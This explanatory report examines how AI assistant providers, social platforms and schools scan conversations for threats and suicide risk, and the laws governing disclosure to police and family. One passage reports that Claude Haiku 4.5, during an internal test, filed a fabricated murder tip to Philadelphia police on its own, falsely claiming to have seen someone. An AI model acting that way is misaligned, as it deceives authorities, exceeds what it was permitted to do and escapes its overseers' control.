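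In Tarasoff, the risk of unnecessary warnings was reasonable to accept because the therapist knew his patient and, according to the victim's parents, had predicted the killing. An operator that scans millions of conversations would give many more unnecessary warnings, mostly about people it knows nothing about.

California later narrowed the *Tarasoff* duty to warn. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court refused to extend it to warning a suicidal patient's parents. The legislature then limited liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. *Tarasoff* therefore gives little support for telling Ana's sister that Ana may be suicidal, but more support for warning Ana's landlord if she threatens him.

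### Police entry to give emergency aid

If a referral brings American police to Ana's door, they may knock without special justification, as any visitor may. But they normally need a warrant to go into a home, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a woman had asked the police to check on her husband after an argument. He told the officers on his porch that he was not suicidal, but agreed to go to hospital for an evaluation. After he left, they entered the house and took his handguns. A lower court approved the entry as "community caretaking", a phrase from an earlier ruling on the search of an impounded car. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that recognising the helpful tasks police perform does not create "an open-ended license to perform them anywhere". Justice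 Alito added that such tasks vary widely and have "no clear limit on how far they might extend".

*Caniglia* left the exception for emergency aid in place, because the officers had not defended their entry on that ground. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how much evidence that exception requires. William Case had told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. The line went silent, and she feared he had already done so. The officers who came to his house knew he had threatened suicide before. Through a window, they saw what looked like a suicide note, and nobody answered when they shouted. They entered about 40 minutes after arriving, and one of them shot and wounded Case when he came out of a closet holding what looked like a gun.

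The Court unanimously held that the entry was lawful. The police need no warrant if there is "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a person in the home is badly hurt or is about to be. Case had argued for probable cause, the usual standard for searching a home for evidence of a crime, but the Court thought that standard belonged to criminal investigations. It also rejected reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for stopping someone in the street. The Court did not say how likely the danger must be.

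Officers who enter to give aid may search only as far as they reasonably need to in order to deal with the emergency and stay safe. That limit did little to help Case, who was shot after police entered to save his life. He could not exclude the evidence from the entry because the entry was lawful, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor warned that police can make a mental-health crisis more dangerous, so entering may not always be reasonable. She suggested that officers could first try to talk by phone or ask family or mental-health professionals to help. Justice Gorsuch traced the exception to a common-law right to enter someone's property to prevent serious harm. In the version he quoted, the right does not apply if the rescuer knows, or has reason to know, that the person does not want help. The majority did not adopt that condition.

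An AI company's referral would usually give officers less evidence than Case's former girlfriend did. She knew him, had just heard his voice and met the officers outside the house. A report that software flagged Ana's message and a reviewer agreed is enough reason for police to knock on her door. Whether they could force it open would depend on the message and on what else they learned.

### The exceptions compared

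| Exception | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | What may be disclosed | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Medical or safety need at work or in education | Objective necessity; no less intrusive alternative | Employer, school or supplier | Grants no power to disclose; bars other uses of the data | Regulators and courts |
| GDPR, Article 9(2)(c) | Danger to life, and a person unable to consent | Necessity | Organisation that controls the data | What is necessary to protect life | Data protection authorities and courts |
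| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.512(j) | Serious and imminent threat to health or safety | Good-faith belief | Health provider or insurer | Necessary health information, to someone able to reduce the threat | Health department, which defers to good-faith judgement |
| FERPA, 34 CFR 99.36 | Articulable and significant threat in an emergency | Rational basis, given all the circumstances | School | Necessary information from pupils' records, to those who need it to protect someone | Written record; Education Department defers to the school |
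| 18 USC 2702(b)(8) | Emergency with danger of death or serious physical injury | Good-faith belief | Communications provider | Related messages, to a government body | No automatic review of each disclosure |
| Tarasoff duty | Serious danger of violence to another person | Professional standard of care | Therapist | What reasonable protection requires, including a warning | Negligence lawsuit |
| Emergency-aid entry | Occupant seriously injured or in imminent danger of it | Objectively reasonable basis | Police officers | Permits entry; does not govern disclosure | Court, if someone challenges the entry |

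### Which rules reach an assistant's provider?

The GDPR applies to a company that offers an assistant to people in the EU. The AI Act's ban applies only if the assistant infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education. HIPAA does not cover a general-purpose assistant, even if many people use it as a therapist, but it can apply when a company handles patient information for a hospital. FERPA can apply when a company keeps pupils' records for a school.

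Tarasoff concerned therapists, so a court would have to extend it before it bound a software company. The majority in that case left open whether someone who can foresee harm might have a duty to protect the victim even without a special relationship. The Fourth Amendment limits what police may do after a referral but does not restrict a private company that scans conversations on its own initiative.

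Of these laws, the Stored Communications Act is the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Congress passed it in 1986 for companies that carry people's messages or store and process data for them. An assistant also takes part in the conversation, so a court could decide that the Act does not cover its provider. The Act would then not restrict the provider's disclosures, so the provider would not need the emergency exception. Ana would have to rely mainly on state law and the company's privacy policy.

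Most of these exceptions assume that somebody already knows about a particular episode. Poddar confided in his psychologist, Case phoned his former girlfriend, and a school official must be able to explain the threat. Deferring to the decision-maker makes sense when one person is judging one case with some knowledge of it, but much less sense when an automated detector is flagging people. In the earlier example of a million users, fewer than three alerts in a hundred were correct. A company that knew this could hardly believe in good faith that each person it flagged was in imminent danger, at least until someone had read the conversation.

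Defenders of scanning can argue, largely correctly in the United States, that these rules mostly govern disclosure and so do not forbid searching. But the company's freedom to scan then comes from gaps in federal privacy law, and the conditions attached to the emergency exceptions do not apply to scanning. A hospital has to believe that a threat is serious and imminent before it discloses one patient's information, while an AI assistant's provider can search every conversation without believing that anyone is in danger.

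The GDPR, by contrast, requires a legal basis for scanning as well as for disclosure. Lawmakers who wanted continuous scanning have generally written separate rules for it. The EU passed a temporary derogation so that messaging services could scan for child abuse, and several US states passed laws requiring chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts.

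## What do AI assistants now detect and report in the name of safety?

US federal law largely leaves decisions about scanning to the companies that do it, so what happens to Ana's message depends mostly on how her assistant's provider built its system. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all have ways to alert someone outside the conversation, but they differ in what they look for and whom they tell.

### How a conversation reaches the police at OpenAI

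OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the main software tools the company uses to monitor activity on its services. Classifiers sort content into categories, such as threats. Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, can consider what a sentence means in context. Blocklists catch items the company has already prohibited. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. It can find copies of a known image, but it can't assess a new sentence like Ana's. OpenAI also looks into reports from users and outsiders.

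OpenAI's software searches conversations for signs of danger and for breaches of the company's rules, which cover threats and violence but also illicit activity, property damage and attempts to get round its safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have reasons to monitor conversations even if no user were ever in danger. It refers cases to the police through the same process it uses to enforce its rules.

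A trained reviewer then assesses each flagged account or conversation. According to OpenAI, the reviewer considers the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or escalate it for closer review. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

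OpenAI investigates further when a case shows signs of potentially serious real-world harm, and staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a rule requiring a target, means and timing would miss people who plan violence without telling ChatGPT all three. OpenAI has already faced a lawsuit over a user it flagged but did not report before a mass shooting in British Columbia. But flexible criteria make it hard for users to predict what will lead to a referral. Pettit's life-savers, by contrast, had a plan for each kind of emergency that bathers could have read in advance.

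A user who loses an account can appeal, and OpenAI will restore the account if the appeal succeeds. The company does not list police referrals among the enforcement actions users can appeal. An appeal would usually come too late anyway, since OpenAI cannot undo a police visit.

The police referrals OpenAI describes all concern harm to others. If Ana means she wants to die, ChatGPT should give her details of local crisis services and encourage her to contact a professional or someone she trusts. In the most serious cases, it directs users to emergency help. As an adult, Ana would have to make the call herself, unless she had already named a contact for OpenAI to notify.

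### A contact the user has chosen

OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. In the ChatGPT settings, an adult user can name one other adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if that person accepts within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. Requiring the contact's consent is reasonable because they may have to respond to a frightening message in the middle of the night.

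Suppose the software flags Ana's messages as a sign that she may seriously harm herself. ChatGPT tells her OpenAI may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they decide the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, her sister receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice encourages her to check on Ana and links to advice on handling sensitive conversations.

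Because the warning comes before the human review, it also reaches users whom the software has flagged by mistake, some of whom will find it upsetting. But Ana learns what is happening while she can still explain that she meant the flat, which partly meets Tronto's requirement that a carer attend to the other person's response. If Ana is in danger, the warning might lead her to ring her sister, or to close the app or remove her sister as a contact, which OpenAI allows at any time. OpenAI does not explain whether removing a contact stops a notice that reviewers are already considering.

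OpenAI aims to review conversations flagged by its software in under an hour. A small team can do that only if the software flags few conversations, so it may miss some people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges that, even after review, a notice may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

The case for the feature rests largely on evidence that social connection protects people from suicide. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on the feature, argues that people find it easier to seek support when they have already chosen someone they trust. This is a good reason to let Ana name her sister and to suggest that Ana call her. It is weaker evidence for the notice, because a call that Ana chose to make may help her more than one prompted by a company's notice.

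Users opt in to Trusted Contact notices, but that choice does not determine whether OpenAI monitors their conversations. Months before Trusted Contact existed, OpenAI estimated how many users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it must have analysed conversations from people who had not signed up for such a feature.

### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, OpenAI notifies a parent instead of a chosen contact. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can adjust the settings but cannot read the conversations. In the rare cases when OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. It shares only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety.

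In July 2026, Meta introduced safety alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes how parents are alerted if their teenager's conversation with Meta AI, the company's assistant, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

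Meta built a dedicated AI system to find conversations with clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, using signals it developed with experts. Instagram already alerted supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. Meta mentions no such minimum for chats, so a single conversation may be enough to trigger an alert.

Meta's staff review every flagged chat before the company alerts a parent. Meta links this to its continuing work on the detector, so the reviews may stop once it trusts the software more. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. It acknowledges that some parents will receive alerts without real cause for concern, but calls the approach the right starting point.

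Under this rule, reviewers screen out clear mistakes but not doubtful cases. If Ana were 15 and her mother used the supervision tools, a reviewer who could not tell whether Ana meant the flat or her life would have to send the alert. OpenAI's wording is also wider because "acute distress" could include a panic attack or a bad break-up unrelated to self-harm.

Meta's choice is easy to defend if the parent is kind. She can ask her daughter what she meant, and an awkward conversation is better than even a small chance of missing a child in danger. Larry Magid, who heads the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely and pressed for this approach, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk.

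The choice is harder to defend if the parent is violent, or if the teenager was writing about something she has good reason to hide at home. Meta sends parents advice on how to approach the conversation, which may help if they are frightened but will do little to restrain an abusive parent. An adult can choose a different contact, but a supervised teenager cannot choose who receives the alert. Although ChatGPT warns adults before it alerts their trusted contact, neither company's announcement describes warning teenagers before telling their parents.

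In the same announcement, Meta wrote that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide. This would cover adults as well as teenagers, and Meta mentions no opt-in. Facebook and Instagram already made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year, but those were for posts, which people usually write for others to see, unlike the sentence Ana wrote to an AI assistant.

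Meta's plan goes further than the system OpenAI describes, which shares an adult's suicidal thoughts outside the company only if the adult has named a contact. Meta's plan could also reach people who have no one to name. A wellness check needs stronger evidence than a message to a parent does, so Meta is right to use stricter wording, "imminent risk", for contacting emergency services. Whether that wording sets a stricter standard in practice will depend on how Meta's reviewers handle ambiguous cases.

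### Threats that Anthropic reported to the police

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has referred at least three users to law enforcement since August 2026. All three had apparently threatened other people, not themselves.

In the San Francisco case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the police report, which the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, had obtained. According to the report, Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill its employees. The company contacted them at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. A spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards process had worked as intended. The man told the Standard that he had been joking,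 and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

Anthropic had reason to take the threat seriously. Brinsa notes that, days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But the company waited from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning, which is a long time if it believed an attack was imminent. The delay would be easier to understand if the software or the reviewers had only just found the message.

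Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, also points out that, according to the Standard's story, Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. He objects that the company reported a man for what he wrote and then withheld the evidence. The refusal protected some of the man's privacy, but it also kept officers from judging for themselves whether he sounded serious, and seeing the messages might have helped him. The police had little besides Anthropic's account, whereas Ana's sister can draw on years of knowing Ana when OpenAI sends her a notice without the transcript.

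The second case led to a criminal charge. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, takes these times from press coverage of the arrest report.

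Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, describes an arrest report in which investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. A woman's statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary".

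Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

A Florida woman's use of Claude as a diary may matter legally as well as morally. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) notes that the law on threats applies only if the person makes the threat in a way that lets someone else view it. A paper diary in a locked drawer would probably not qualify, but prosecutors could argue that a chat does because Anthropic's reviewers may read it. Anthropic's safety monitoring would then help establish the crime.

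The woman's explanation does not show that she was harmless, since people can write real plans in diaries. A deputy who is told that someone has threatened his office and bought a gun can hardly ignore it. But if she was writing to get rid of her anger, a visit from someone trained in mental-health crises might have served her and the deputies better than a felony charge.

In the most recent case, on 24 November, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, became annoyed with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police, according to local reports cited in New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). The police traced him through his internet address and went to his home on 2 December, while a tactical unit stood by. They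 found no explosives. He told them he had sworn at the chatbot as a joke because its answer had made him angry (Kim, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*). The officers judged that he posed no danger and ended the operation.

Lin and Yang (2026), in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*, add that South Korean police were still considering whether his words were punishable, since he had written them to an AI system and not on a public forum. The Florida law raises a similar question.

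The visit came eight days after his message, even though Kim reports that Anthropic passed the message on immediately. Such a delay is normal in a criminal investigation that crosses a border, but it would be far too long to prevent an imminent attack. The police also seem to have received different amounts of information in each case. Officers in San Francisco did not see the messages in their case, but investigators in Florida could quote the ones in theirs, and Anthropic reportedly sent the FBI the South Korean man's message.

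In two of the three cases, the threat was against Anthropic itself, so the company was judging how dangerous a user was while its own staff were the possible victims. That gave it more reason than anyone to act, but also made it harder to assess the user impartially. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic's security staff separately track "persons of interest" over time, and were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. OpenAI or Meta would face the same conflict of interest if a user threatened its offices. One remedy would be for someone outside the threatened company to review such cases, at least when there is time.

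None of the three cases is known to have prevented an attack, but a prevented attack would leave little trace. The men in San Francisco and Namyangju both said they were joking, though they might have said so even if they were guilty. In Namyangju, officers searched for explosives and found none, which is better evidence than the man's explanation.

### What Anthropic's policies permit

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Other Anthropic documents set narrower conditions. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 refers to "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person", according to the Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida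 Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). A support page quoted by Dellinger refers to an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, where prompt disclosure may prevent it.

Suppose Ana wrote that she would smash her landlord's car windows while he was away. Nobody would be in danger of injury, but Anthropic's privacy policy might still allow a report if the company considered the damage serious. The narrower conditions would not allow one, and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act does not cover property damage either. Preventing such damage is a legitimate aim, but it is not a care-based reason.

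The narrower wording comes from documents about government requests, so Anthropic may have meant it to cover only its responses to the police, not its own referrals. A user who read only those documents would still expect more privacy than the privacy policy provides. The report on government requests lists no emergency requests from law enforcement in that half-year, but it does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

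Anthropic, like OpenAI, also uses this monitoring for ordinary enforcement. Its Safeguards Team designs detection and monitoring to enforce the company's usage policy, and the company may warn users or suspend or close their accounts. Between July and December 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't measure how often Anthropic misreads a threat. Anthropic can reverse its own bans, but it could not reverse an arrest.

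### When a model contacts the police by itself

In the San Francisco and Florida cases, Anthropic, not Claude, contacted the police after software flagged the conversation or a user's words came to the company's attention. A model with internet access can also contact the police without the company deciding to do so. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police during an internal test. The model filled in an online form without giving a name or contact details and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description.

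The tip was a failure of control over an AI agent rather than a referral, because no user had made a threat and no employee had decided to report one. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for its internal tests. It is harder to hold anyone accountable when a model files a report by itself, because there may be no person who made that judgement, and the police may not know that the report came from a machine. If a company reports Ana, she or a court can ask its staff what they saw and why they acted.

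### The systems compared

The table compares the companies' own systems and leaves out the Philadelphia tip. "None described" means that the company, in its account of the system, doesn't mention giving the user a specific warning before telling someone else. A privacy policy may still give users general notice.

| System | Who is covered | Opt-in | What the company infers | Who is told | Warning to the user |
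|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI police referral | ChatGPT users | No | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Police | None described |
| OpenAI parental notification | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Through linked accounts | Possible acute distress | Parent | None described |
| OpenAI Trusted Contact | Adults who have named a contact | Yes, by the user and the contact | Serious safety concern about self-harm | Chosen contact | Yes, before human review |
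| Meta AI parent alert | Teenagers under Instagram supervision | Through supervision tools | Possible risk of suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous cases | Supervising parent | None described |
| Meta AI emergency contact, planned in July 2026 | Adults and teenagers | None described | Imminent risk of suicide | Emergency services | None described |
| Anthropic referral | Claude users | No | Risk of serious harm to people or property | Law enforcement | None described |

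## What happened when social platforms scanned for suicide and child abuse?

Meta's plan to contact emergency services about conversations with its AI assistant builds on years of doing the same with posts. In March 2017, the company, then named Facebook, started using software to look for signs of suicide risk. The software scans nearly every post on the platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

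### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes software that searches posts and live videos for patterns that suggest someone is thinking of suicide. According to VICE News, the software looks for comments such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" so it can find a video that worried viewers have replied to but not reported. These comments are useful because they often come from people who know the person. A detector that reads Ana's chat has no such comments to use, since only the assistant replies to her.

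A trained member of staff then reviews the post, whether the software or a worried friend flagged it (Facebook, 2018). If the reviewer thinks the person who posted is at risk, Facebook shows that person helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger may be imminent, Facebook may contact the local authorities. In one case, police in Chautauqua County, New York, traced a woman through her mobile phone and took her to hospital. Gizmodo Australia reported that the officers told this story in a video Facebook produced, so the company presumably chose a case that went well.

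Facebook did not offer the software in the EU. Guy Rosen, a vice president, said it would eventually be available "worldwide, except the EU", and Becker's Hospital Review attributes the exclusion to the EU's strict privacy protections. The likely obstacle was the law on health data, which would probably have required Facebook to get explicit consent from the users it scanned, even though they wrote their posts for friends to see. Because of the exclusion, researchers with access to Facebook's data could have compared users in the EU with users elsewhere to help test whether the software prevented deaths.

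Outside researchers could learn very little about the accuracy of Facebook's suicide-detection software. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook had disclosed few technical details. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) reports that a product manager said the software was more accurate than users' reports of suicide and self-injury. But if user reports were wrong nine times in ten, software that was wrong four times in five would still be more accurate. The comparison also leaves out people whom both the software and other users missed. To check the claim, a researcher would need the reviewers' decisions, a record of what the police found, and a sample of posts that nobody had flagged.

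In November 2017, Facebook reported that its software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month, and by September 2018 the total was over 1,000. Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day. That figure covers posts the company learned about by any route, and it counts referrals rather than visits, so it can't be used to measure how much the software's contribution has grown.

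The total of 19,000 referrals also doesn't show how often Meta was right. If 90% of the referrals concerned someone in immediate danger, Meta alerted emergency services to 17,100 people who needed them and 1,900 who did not. If the share was 27%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 users, the figures were about 5,100 and 13,900.

A correct referral may also have made no difference, because a friend who saw the post might already have called for help. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says that wellness checks have saved lives. With so many referrals, some checks very likely did, but the number of referrals doesn't show how many lives were saved, or how many people died after posts that nobody flagged.

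### Samaritans Radar

Facebook's software sent its alerts to trained staff first. Three years earlier, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans had sent alerts straight to other Twitter users through Samaritans Radar, a free web app launched on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have the app check the tweets of people they followed for particular words and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond. Samaritans presented this as a second chance to see a worrying tweet the subscriber might have missed.

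The subscribers had agreed to this, but Samaritans had neither notified the people whose tweets the app checked nor asked for their consent. With OpenAI's Trusted Contact, Ana chooses her sister. With Radar, her sister could have signed up to watch Ana without her consent, but so could a violent former boyfriend. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* describes how people quickly saw that stalkers and trolls could use the app. More accurate alerts would have made this danger worse, because they would have told a bully when his victim was at her weakest.

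Critics also feared that people would censor their own tweets. Samaritans acknowledged the concern that Twitter would then become less safe for people who went there for support.

The charity argued that the tweets were public and that it was neither the controller nor the processor of the data, the two roles that carry duties under data protection law. It added that if it did have such duties, the vital interests at stake would probably exempt it. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) rejected the claim that the charity was not a controller. It also agreed with Paul Bernal, a legal scholar, that the main problem was that many vulnerable people felt threatened by the app. Nissenbaum's theory helps explain why people could object to the app even though the tweets were public. Seeing a tweet about a bad night among hundreds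 of others is different from receiving an email that flags it as a possible sign of suicide.

Samaritans suspended the Radar app on 7 November, nine days after its launch, and apologised a week later. It eventually closed the app permanently and deleted the data. Samaritans' chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, said the decision followed concerns about privacy and data protection, Civil Society reported. Apparently no one has published a test of how often the alerts were right. A phrase search would have been unreliable for a sentence as ambiguous as Ana's.

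### The EU's exception for child-abuse scanning

Radar scanned only public tweets. Software that looks for child abuse also scans private messages, to protect children who may have no other way to get help. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since 21 December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging services. Some of these services were already scanning messages for abuse, so in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary derogation, an exception that let them continue. The derogation permits scanning but does not require it.

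The derogation was temporary because lawmakers expected to replace it with a permanent law. They extended it in 2024, until 3 April 2026, and the European Commission then proposed another two years. The European Parliament wanted a shorter extension with a narrower scope. According to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament's position would have let companies search for grooming or previously unknown images only in targeted cases, after a concrete report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the derogation expired.

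Supporters of scanning thought this would leave children in danger. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The EPP Group, the largest group in the Parliament, said that companies' voluntary searches had produced up to 99% of reports of child abuse material, and that these reports had triggered four out of five criminal investigations. Even if those figures are somewhat too high, scanning leads the police to victims and offenders they would otherwise miss.

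The group also claimed that as many as 55,000 reports a day were going missing. That figure is hard to accept in full, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported. These four companies continued scanning after the legal permission and its safeguards had expired.

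The EU restored the derogation on 23 July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) accepts that voluntary scanning, whatever its purpose, interferes with every user's privacy. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies must also offer a way to complain and must delete the data within 12 months. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *Chat Control 2* that from 1 February 2027 they have to publish figures on false positives.

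Negotiators working on the permanent law have provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that the two sides still disagreed on important points and were due to negotiate again on 8 December.

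### What the official error figures measure

The first version of the derogation already required companies to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) collected the results for 2021 and 2022 from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X. None of the companies gave separate error figures for each technology. Most counted how often they reversed a decision after a user appealed, and the Commission noted that this is not necessarily what statisticians mean by a false positive.

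In 2022, Meta acted on 6.6 million images and videos in conversations that included an EU user. Users appealed about 29,000 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 3,700 items, which is nearly 13% of the appeals but only 0.06% of all the items. The true error rate could be higher than 0.06%, because some wrongly accused users may have been too frightened or ashamed to appeal. Google received 378 appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled and restored none, which could mean that it made no mistakes or that it did not recognise them.

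In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers examined 75 files from the EU as potential abuse material and confirmed 31. Their review kept the other 44 from being reported to the authorities. That is more than half of the files, although 75 is a small number.

None of the five companies provided data on detecting grooming in text, so the Commission's figures cover only images and videos. They do not measure how often software misclassifies a conversation.

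### A father whom Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's genital infection for a doctor. The New York Times, which published his story in August 2022, called him Mark. His wife sent the pictures to the medical provider, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which worked.

Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. Its software had flagged them after his phone uploaded them to Google's servers. Human moderators then agreed that they broke the company's rules, according to the Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*. Google rejected Mark's appeal. According to Gizmodo, Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, which passed the case to law enforcement. US law requires companies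 to report apparent child abuse that they find, so Google had less discretion than a company deciding whether to refer a suicidal user to the police.

Ten months later, Mark was notified that the San Francisco police had investigated him. They had obtained search warrants for his Google data and gone through his internet searches, location history, messages, documents, photographs and videos, according to Newser's *Google Deletes Dad's Account Over Medical Photos of Son*. The police concluded that "no crime occurred", The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reported. Google still refused to restore his account, even though he had the police report. He lost his email, more than a decade of contacts, pictures of his son's first years and his phone number. A spokesperson said the company followed US law in defining abuse material, according to PhoneArena's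 *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*. A father in Texas had a similar experience and did not get his account back either.

Two cases cannot show how common such errors are. In 2021, Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Many of those reports may have helped protect children. But Mark's case shows a flaw in counting errors by successful appeals. Had he lived in the EU, Google would have counted his appeal as rejected, and the error rate would have stayed the same even though a police report cleared him.

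### From posts and images to conversations

A friend who sees a worrying post or tweet can call, but people often confide in an assistant because nobody else is there, which gives the company more reason to respond. Because the conversation is private, disclosing it is also a greater intrusion. Many people objected to Radar even though it scanned only what they had published, and Ana may tell an assistant things she would never post.

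Scanning for child abuse is closer to monitoring by an AI assistant in one respect, because it covers private messages. But much of it relies on hash-matching, which finds copies of known images without judging what the sender meant. Mark's photographs were new, so Google's software and moderators had to judge them, and got them wrong.

Searching for grooming is the closest equivalent to suicide detection, because both involve interpreting a conversation. The EU derogation restricts grooming searches to objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. It also requires that text-scanning software be unable to "deduce the substance of the content". A suicide detector could hardly meet that condition, because it has to understand the substance of Ana's message to tell whether she is writing about damp or suicide.

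The derogation would probably not apply to Ana's chat with an assistant anyway, since it covers services that carry messages between people, and its sole purpose is to combat child abuse. Its exclusion of encrypted messages would not help her either. Encryption can keep a messaging company from reading what she sends to her sister, but an assistant's provider has to process her words to answer them.

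The moderators could not have known from Mark's photographs alone that a doctor was waiting to receive them. Google might have had a good reason not to ask him before reporting him, because a real abuser could use the warning to destroy evidence. That risk gave it no reason to ignore the police report afterwards, and asking Ana whether she is suicidal carries no such risk.

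## What has monitoring of pupils for self-harm found?

Schools ought to be one of the better places for a care-based exception, because an alert from school monitoring software usually goes to someone who knows the child or can at least find them in class the next morning. Google's moderators, by contrast, knew nothing about the father they reported. Schools are also one of the largest places for such an exception, with some estimates putting nearly half of American pupils under this kind of monitoring, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*.

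### What the software reads, and when

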